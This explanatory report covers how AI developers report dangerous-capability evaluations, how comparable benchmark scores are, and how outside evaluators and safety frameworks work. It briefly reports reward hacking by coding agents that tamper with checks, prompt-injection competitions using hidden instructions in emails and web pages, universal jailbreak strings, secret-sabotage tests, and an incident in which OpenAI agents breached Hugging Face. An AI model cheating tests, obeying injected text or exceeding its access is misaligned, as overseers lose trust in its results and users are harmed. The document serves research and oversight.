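1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 33) ≈ 1.96 × 0.080 ≈ 0.16

So the margin is about 16 percentage points, and the interval runs from 54% to 86%. If the developer had set its threshold at 60%, the model's true score could be above or below it.

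Since n is under a square root, it takes four times as many questions to halve the margin.

| Number of questions | Margin at a score of 70% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points | 42% to 98% |
| 33 | 16 points | 54% to 86% |
| 100 | 9 points | 61% to 79% |
| 300 | 5 points | 65% to 75% |

The formula is crude for very small tests and for scores close to 0 or 100%. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, has the example of a model that gets 83 questions out of 100 right, with an interval from 74% to 89%. The simple formula gives 76% to 90%. The Wilson method, which copes better with extreme scores, gives ISED's figures. If another model got 87 right, the two intervals would overlap, and the second model might not be better at all. (Overlap is only a rough guide. When both models answer the same questions, it is better to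 compare them question by question.)

Running the same 33 questions ten times would not help much, because it would average out the randomness in the model's answers but leave the test with only 33 questions. STREAM requires developers to report an interval, its confidence level and the number of runs, but not which source of variation the interval covers. A developer could therefore meet the criterion with an interval based only on repeated runs, and that interval may be much too narrow.

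The formula also treats all questions as equally hard. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested statistical models that can allow for differences between questions, using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, these methods measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

An average can also hide rare, dangerous answers. If a model's typical answer is harmless but one in fifty would really help an attacker, the attacker can keep asking until they get one. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases.

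### Compared with whom?

A model's test score needs a baseline, such as experts' scores on the same questions. Without one, readers will judge the score as they would an exam mark, and 59% will seem mediocre. But virology questions can be hard even for specialists, as the experts' low scores in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 showed.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with older Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues compared the Gemini scores in Google's report with expert scores from published research. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and had plausibly matched them on the other three, which is much more worrying than a modest improvement over older models.

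They disclose a weakness in their comparison. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini did, so the result makes Gemini look better against them than it should. STREAM requires developers to report any such difference between the tests given to the model and to people.

Human test-takers also need elicitation. A virologist with no internet access and no reason to try hard will do worse than one who can look things up and earn a bonus, and a low human baseline makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The developer therefore has to report how many people took the test, how it recruited them, what they were allowed to use and how long they had. It also has to report their field and training, since "expert" could mean a professor of virology or someone with a recent biology degree.

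If a human baseline would be illegal, too expensive, or pointless because models have long outperformed experts, the developer can explain why it has none and offer another point of comparison, such as danger levels set by a panel of specialists. A small developer can show that its model scores lower than a more capable one already on the market. McCaslin and colleagues accept this but warn that as the models used for comparison improve, a new model can look unremarkable even when its abilities are dangerous.

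### From score to decision

STREAM's last category requires the developer to state what it concluded about the risk, what it did as a result, and how much weight it gave each piece of evidence. The developer also has to describe the results that would have changed its conclusion, called falsification conditions. Without them, a developer that wants to launch can explain away almost any score, for example by claiming that the test was too easy or that the experts weren't trying.

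In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with its help. A reader could check the published results against each condition.

Pre-registration means recording such conditions before seeing the results, either in public or with a credible outsider, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. In the example, the developer sends its conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before it starts testing. It can still change its interpretation later, but it has to say so.

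Nobody yet knows how to weigh these tests against one another, so a formula fixed in advance could force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and suggest pre-registering a set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk without binding the developer. This seems a sensible compromise. A developer that departed from its own conditions would have to explain why, and the explanation would probably be among the most useful parts of the report.

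OpenAI's safety framework refers to "indicative thresholds", and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. But as of spring 2025, neither company had said concretely which combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

STREAM also requires a forecast of how the model might improve as people find better ways to use it. The forecast must cover the next three to six months, or the next 12 to 24 months for open-weight models. The developer must report how much time its staff had to consider the results before launch, because in some past releases staff had only hours or days. It must also disclose any serious disagreement among them, for example if three people on a safety team of eight thought the company had underrated the risk.

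### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. The reports came out between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed of the time. For most of the tests, two researchers graded the report separately, then all three met to settle their differences, occasionally by a vote. Only one researcher did the first round of grading for Gemini. The researchers sent their grades to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing the paper, which appeared in October.

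All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading other people's reports against their own list. STREAM came out after those reports, so the grades measure how closely the developers had matched the list without having seen it.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. A test has either human or automated graders, for example, so no single test has to meet more than 23. For 16 of the 23, at least one report reached the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report reached the full level. No report met any of the remaining seven. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions.

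Sixteen out of 23 is a generous figure because it combines the best parts of three reports. The o3 report met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but on only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Claude 4's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini's at most 5 of 19. The reports also had different gaps. For the virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human baseline that OpenAI and Anthropic both included.

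Each developer could improve its reports a good deal by copying its rivals' reporting practices. Some of the missing facts were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so developers only needed to repeat them. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, which counts against Google because it splits its reporting across several documents.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and none of the three came close. That threshold is too strict. Readers need to know the answer format and whether the model refused half the questions to interpret a score, but they don't need a forecast of the developer's next model.

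All of this describes spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), published that November, covers eight companies and newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It notes that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version of Sonnet 4.5 it released, and that it prioritised biological risks and did not test for chemical ones. But the institute did not use STREAM's criteria, so we can't tell from its findings whether the count of 16 has risen.

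### What governments recommend

Official advice on reporting evaluations is newer than STREAM, and much of it is still provisional. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Compliance is voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March, and in July the international network's guidance still linked to the January draft, so it is safest to treat the document as unfinished.

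The draft concentrates on what models can do. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. Two models that both score 70% on a 100-question test are different products if one gets the same 70 questions right every time and the other gets a different 70 right on each run.

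The international network moved faster. Its ten members reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that they had completed their guidance by the time they met in Seoul the following July. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, where a developer has the most to gain from being vague. The members have agreed on a good deal about how to produce a score, but they have not yet tried to agree on what a developer should conclude from one.

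ISED's post is shorter and applies to all evaluators, including developers. ISED says they should explain what a test is for and in which settings its results apply, describe the method, identify the exact model and its settings, and state the limits and uncertainty of the results. They should also disclose conflicts of interest. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts, although its criteria cover who wrote and graded a test. A developer that tests its own model has an obvious conflict, but readers may not know when an outside tester depends on the developer for income. ISED favours reporting templates but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming.

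On 24 November 2026 the agency published another draft, SP 2400-801, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. Comments are due by 22 February. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies must now use for AI in official communications. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with and without a model's help, and the researchers measure the difference. STREAM offers only preliminary advice on these studies. They matter more as models improve, because a benchmark can't rule out a dangerous ability once every new model outscores experts on it.

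### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of their reports. Publishing a realistic test of weapons knowledge would spread some of that knowledge, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help other people do the same.

STREAM's first solution is to redact sensitive details from sample questions. The standard's own sample question hides these details but still shows the kind of task, how much detail a good answer needs, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI published redacted questions in 2024, so this is feasible.

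Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may train on them and then do well from memory, a problem known as contamination. ISED argues that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of the questions, partly because developers can use published ones to generate more practice material. STREAM requires only one sample question per test, so it conflicts with this advice less than it might seem to.

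NIST now runs a programme that tests AI models on secret questions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, specialists submit datasets, which NIST uses to test models without letting developers train on them. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The drawback of keeping the questions secret is that outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes.

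McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation for details too sensitive to publish even in part. The developer shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in a statement included in the model report. The developer is then not marked down for the omission. Reed and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for elicitation methods that a company wants to keep from its competitors. ISED advises giving the public enough detail to understand the results, while trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of any weakness to fix it.

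The value of an attestation is limited by what the attester was able to see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time. They propose three levels for describing access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its replies, with minimal information about how it works. At the highest, they can examine its internals and have comprehensive information. "An independent institute reviewed our methods" could describe either level. Attesters could remove the ambiguity by stating what access they had and how many days they spent.

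## Can outsiders compare and check developers' results?

Two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. Different groups reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the groups' different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers.

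### Same name, different test

Two runs of the same benchmark can easily differ by accident. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite from Stanford, and compared the scores with HELM's official records question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common, although both followed the same procedure, because the data-processing software had put the source data in a different order. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained only blank answers, which scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored slightly above zero.

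The program used to run a model can also affect its score. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. When testers ran the models with Claude Code instead of a program called CORE-Agent, one version of Claude Opus became substantially more accurate and another became less accurate. Readers therefore can't allow for a better tool by subtracting the same few points from every model's score.

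Sometimes only the arithmetic differs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

L is the model's total error over the text and N is the text's length. Some programs count the length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that models process. On a standard sample of Wikipedia, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, even though its total error is the same in both cases.

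In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in all. They found that developers often run different tests, and that even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different subsets, tools or amounts of reasoning. Extra attempts and lenient graders can also distort comparisons between companies by raising one company's scores.

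### A full address for each score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a public tool that traces every score through five levels (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). Their example is the claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH".

| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH, a set of mathematics tests |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis, a testing firm's collection of 15 |
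| Benchmark | One dataset with its scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Someone who saw only "MATH" might compare the 0.994 with a rival's score on a different set of problems. Even when the benchmark is identified as MATH-500, reported scores can differ. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 98.9% came from Artificial Analysis, but the worked example attributes 0.994 to the same firm, so the paper contains two figures for what looks like one result.

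### What 102,000 results leave out

In June 2026 the tool covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues use these records to compute four signals: reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability.

The reproducibility signal shows whether a record includes the settings needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues look only for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Tests of agents also need a plan and limits for the run, and no record had either. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none.

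This standard is lenient, since it leaves out the hardware and the random seed. It is also slightly unfair, because some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. A developer may also have stated a setting in a long report without anyone copying it into the database.

Completeness measures how many of 28 fields, such as purpose, scoring and known limitations, have been filled in for a benchmark. The median was 10.7%, or three fields. This low figure probably reflects the tool as much as the benchmarks, because most of the fields come from automatically generated summaries and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper but no generated summary would therefore score badly. A high score doesn't mean that the benchmark is good either, and Reuel and colleagues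 worry that developers will present it as though it did.

The provenance signal covers who reported a result and which risks apply to the benchmark. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an outsider; on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, outsiders were the only source for 383 of 401 models. But outsiders can make mistakes too, and there is usually no second result to compare with theirs. Developer-only results were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The signal relies on evaluators to describe their own relationship to the developer.

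The comparability signal flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5%. Several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark in 181 groups, and 94 of these (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. Only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter were flagged, presumably because most of those pairs had no common metric to compare.

Reuel and colleagues apply the 5% threshold to every benchmark and ignore sampling error. Suppose two organisations test the same model on different samples of n questions, and its true score is p. In 95% of cases, luck alone will produce a gap no larger than about

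1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

For a true score of 70%, that is 13 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.2 points with 12,000. A five-point gap is unremarkable on the small test and strong evidence of a different set-up on the large one. (Luck matters less when both organisations use the same questions.)

Some disagreements may also come from mismatched names. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 by hand and found that their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

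The collection isn't a representative sample either. It overrepresents English-language tests and the largest models, and it includes only what volunteers contributed or software could gather. A better sample would give different percentages. But it would take many mismatched names and missing footnotes to account for the 96.5% figure, so the main finding, that outsiders can rarely rerun a published test from its public record, is probably right.

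### When the benchmark itself fails

Even perfect documentation won't help outsiders compare models if a benchmark is saturated, which happens when models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber evaluations and that it could no longer use them to track progress, according to Transformer's *Going in blind*. The model had also roughly reached the limits that Anthropic had set for ruling out dangerous abilities in AI research, so the company surveyed 16 of its employees instead. Designers can write a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so readers lose the record of how much models have improved.

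Contamination, where a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or answers, is harder to spot because a contaminated score looks like any other. Reuel and colleagues call it one of the most actively discussed threats to benchmarks, but their tool has no separate field for it and leaves it out of the completeness score. They plan to add information about how evaluators looked for contamination and who could see the questions. For now, a benchmark whose answers have been online for years could get a nearly perfect completeness score.

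Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure. Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and count how often it refuses. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 argued that such tests may not show how models behave in real use. A model may refuse at first and then comply as the user gradually changes the context. The refusal rate would then be accurate for single requests but would not measure how safely the model behaves in longer conversations.

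Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Coding benchmarks usually grade a program with automated checks, which an agent can pass by writing the expected answers into the program or tampering with the checks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes this cheating, called reward hacking, as common among modern agents, which sometimes do it even when told not to. NIST warns evaluators that models may have had a chance to learn such tricks in training. A high score could therefore reflect skill at programming or at finding loopholes, and someone has to read the agent's work to find out which.

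### Pooling results

Evaluation Cards gets its test results from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that Batzner and colleagues run with many of the same collaborators. Contributors submit files in a standard format, which record who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. The files can also include every question and answer. Software converts results from three popular harnesses into this format, and a validator checks the formatting. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 results.

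When two groups get different results, as they did for LLaMA 65B, the repository keeps both scores, along with whatever is known about each. This is more useful than an average, which would describe neither test. Pooling results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents, repeated runs and human graders.

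A repository can't recover facts that nobody recorded. The service that ran the model can affect the score, but it was missing or marked unknown in 98% of results. The validator checks only whether a file has the right fields, so someone independent has to run the model to find out whether the contents are true.

### Governments and outside evaluators

Government institutes are an obvious choice for checking developers' results because they don't depend on developers for income. Since 2024 the American and British institutes have tested some major models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. They can also use knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators can't get. But the developer decides what access to give, and the public often learns the results from a few paragraphs in the developer's own system card.

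Public competitions are more open. NIST describes one that its AI centre, CAISI, studied with the British institute, several developers and Gray Swan, a security company. Participants attacked AI agents by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails or web pages. In three weeks, 464 people made more than 240,000 attempts against 13 models, and over 8,000 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. Developers couldn't prepare for a fixed list of attacks because participants kept inventing new ones.

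Private evaluators are now getting deeper access to some developers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models during training. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data and earlier versions of a model, and talk to the staff who built it.

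This access goes far beyond sending requests and reading replies, and it should let evaluators find things that no public benchmark could. It also depends on OpenAI's consent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing to the developer risks losing access to the next model.

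### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have the expertise, the computing power and a motive to find faults. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external filters relaxed. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each learned something unflattering about its own. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help simulated users with plainly harmful plans. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models resisted attempts to extract secret instructions very well but were less robust than o3 and o4-mini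 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. On questions meant to provoke false statements, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more things up.

These findings are a poor basis for a ranking. Anthropic had built much of its test software for Claude, and it made OpenAI's models use tools through plain text instead of the method they were designed for. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

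One of OpenAI's tests also favoured Claude. People had searched for conversations that made OpenAI's models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, but nobody had searched as hard for its weak points. OpenAI also found errors in its automated grading. After allowing for these in one jailbreak test, it judged the Claude models to be about level with o3.

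The exercise was better at finding gaps in testing than at measuring differences between models. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing and quasi-spiritual conversations as checks outside its usual benchmarks. But the models had already been on sale for some time, so the results came too late to affect their release.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had trouble arranging another round of tests on each other's models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to a new agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a legally binding contract, still under negotiation, that would cover commercially available models and bar each company from keeping the other's data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's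 AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the deal had already fallen through at the contract stage. The accounts conflict, and none of them describes a signed agreement.

### One tester for everyone

An outside organisation can avoid some of these problems by running the same tests on every company's models. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios that give an agent a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and that two Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported cheating rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

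The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is too big to dismiss, but a different choice of scenarios could easily change the order of the models that scored 0.8% and 4.1%. If the 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others will score 4%.

Models also rank differently depending on the risk being tested, which an overall safety score would hide. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That test matters most to a company choosing a model to read its customers' emails, while cheating is more relevant to one that wants an agent to write code unsupervised.

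Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a published conflict-of-interest policy and lets others reuse the results, but it still has conflicts to manage. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* (in Bosnian) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and an OpenAI model came first for honesty about tasks. None of this shows that the results are biased. Two of the listed customers did very badly in the same test, and the model from NVIDIA, a Gray Swan partner, also did badly. Still, another laboratory should be able to repeat the tests, because that would be more reassuring than any policy.

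### Protection for people who find flaws

Most outsiders have no contract with a developer. A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to produce forbidden material may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and the developer could close the account or threaten to sue. Even a large company can lose access. Shortly after the 2025 exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had violated its terms by using Claude for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

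In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw before publishing it. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension for the same work.

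The second commitment is harder to put into practice because a researcher testing a safeguard looks much like a criminal trying to get past it, and attackers would claim to be researchers. If developers decided who counted as a researcher, they could exclude their critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another independent body could vet applicants, and that anyone suspended should have a fair way to appeal. Some developers already invite limited testing. OpenAI, for example, offered rewards for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, but only to researchers it had selected, whereas a safe harbour would also protect others.

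Researchers then need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other colleagues, proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected. Sharing reports widely matters because the same flaw often affects models from several companies. In 2023 Kolter and his Gray Swan co-founder, Matt Fredrikson, helped to discover that adding a string of apparently random characters to a request could defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The same strings worked on models from several developers, so telling only one of them would have left the others exposed.

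Software companies have long had procedures for handling security flaws that outsiders report, but AI developers can't copy them exactly. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code. Training a model to resist one jailbreak may not stop a slightly different version of that jailbreak, and developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A deadline for publishing the flaw puts useful pressure on the developer to fix it, but publication could also give everyone else a working attack.

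### Should every developer run every test?

In April 2026, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) proposed in *GPT 5.5* that "all labs run all the tests that any lab runs".

The main benefit would be that developers could no longer choose only the tests that suit them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks in its prompt-injection test and that the newer GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. Mowshowitz thought the first figure too high for a realistic test and pointed to Anthropic's separate results for GPT-5.4. If both companies had run both tests on all their models, readers could have seen whether GPT-5.5 really was worse and how it compared with Claude. They would also have learned which results hold across different tests, which is more informative than a more precise score on one test.

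If four developers each run only their own tests on one model, they need four sets of results. Sharing everything raises that to 16, because the number of runs then grows with the square of the number of developers. The computing cost is still small for ordinary benchmarks. Rerunning all of Every Eval Ever would cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars spent training a leading model.

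People's time would be a bigger problem. Anthropic left OpenAI's o3-pro out of the 2025 exercise because the model didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. Bowman and colleagues concluded that such close coordination would remain a small part of the company's testing, and they preferred to publish tests for others to use. Tests with human experts, such as the 16-hour crop-disease exercise in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, would be even harder to share. Few specialists could take part in them for every release from every developer, and developers wouldn't want to give competitors detailed questions about weapons.

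The most serious objection is that developers would tailor their models to a fixed set of tests. A developer could train on the questions or on close copies of them. A much less obvious method is to make several versions of a model and release whichever scores best. The score would then exaggerate the model's ability even if none of the questions entered the training data. Every developer would have an incentive to do this once customers and regulators started comparing results. Companies might also stop writing tests that expose their own models' worst faults, since rivals could publish better scores on them.

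The full version of the proposal would probably damage the tests it relies on, so a smaller one looks more practical. Developers could all run a modest common set of tests, with the same settings and published answers, while an independent body ran a second set that no developer had seen. A large gap between a model's two scores would suggest that the developer had trained to the public questions. The independent body would have to replace some of the hidden questions regularly and keep others long enough to compare new models with old ones. Developers could keep inventing their own tests, and the best could later join the common set.

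## Which deployment practices do developers share, and where do they differ?

Testing a model reduces risk only if the developer acts on the results. The developer can forbid certain uses, release the model to a small group of customers first, add filters, protect the weights from theft, monitor for abuse or decide not to release the model. Leading developers do most of these things in some form, but they start doing them at different points and are often vague about what would make them stop a release.

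### What 12 companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR, a non-profit that also tests models, looked for nine elements in each framework. The table shows its counts from March and December 2025.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
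|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | 12 |

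All 12 companies promise safeguards, some kind of oversight, and updates. Fewer say what would make them stop, and only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. That is a serious gap, because a threshold is useless if a weak test does not reveal that the model has passed it.

The count covers what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. It also counts very different promises equally. Cohere's framework deals with malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while most of the others focus on catastrophes. The total of 12 leaves out developers with no framework, which makes the shared practices look more common than they are. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework.

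### From usage policies to monitoring

Every large commercial developer forbids some uses of its models and enforces the rules with refusals, filters and account suspensions. Having a usage policy is a firm norm, but what the policies forbid has changed. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

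Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes changes Anthropic made in November 2026. Customers who use Claude for high-risk work in health, law or finance now need a person with the authority to review and change its recommendations. Anthropic can't easily see whether a clinic, for example, has such a person. Anthropic also banned sustained, pointless cruelty towards its models, and enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The ban is much easier to enforce than the review requirement because the cruelty happens entirely where Anthropic's software can detect it.

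Nine of the frameworks in METR's comparison specify when or how often the developer will test a model, typically during training and before and after deployment. Nine also set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some developers add thresholds for self-replication, mass manipulation or models that deceive their developers.

Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. RAND, an American research institute, grades security from 1 to 5 by the attackers it should keep out. In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which extends RAND's level 2 to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary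 of the changes. Anthropic, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders from its main security standard in May 2025, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk.

METR didn't separately count monitoring for abuse after release, so it is hard to say how common this monitoring is outside the largest companies. It can add substantial computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

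A model can do damage long before its public release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California later sued OpenAI, calling the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate controls for research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A cautious developer would both review a model before each new stage and promptly tell the public about any significantly greater risks.

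### Biology in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons, so counting which developers have such thresholds does not distinguish them. The details come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), with some wording taken from METR's quotations.

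| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | "High": gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | A "tracked" level, which triggers an earlier assessment |
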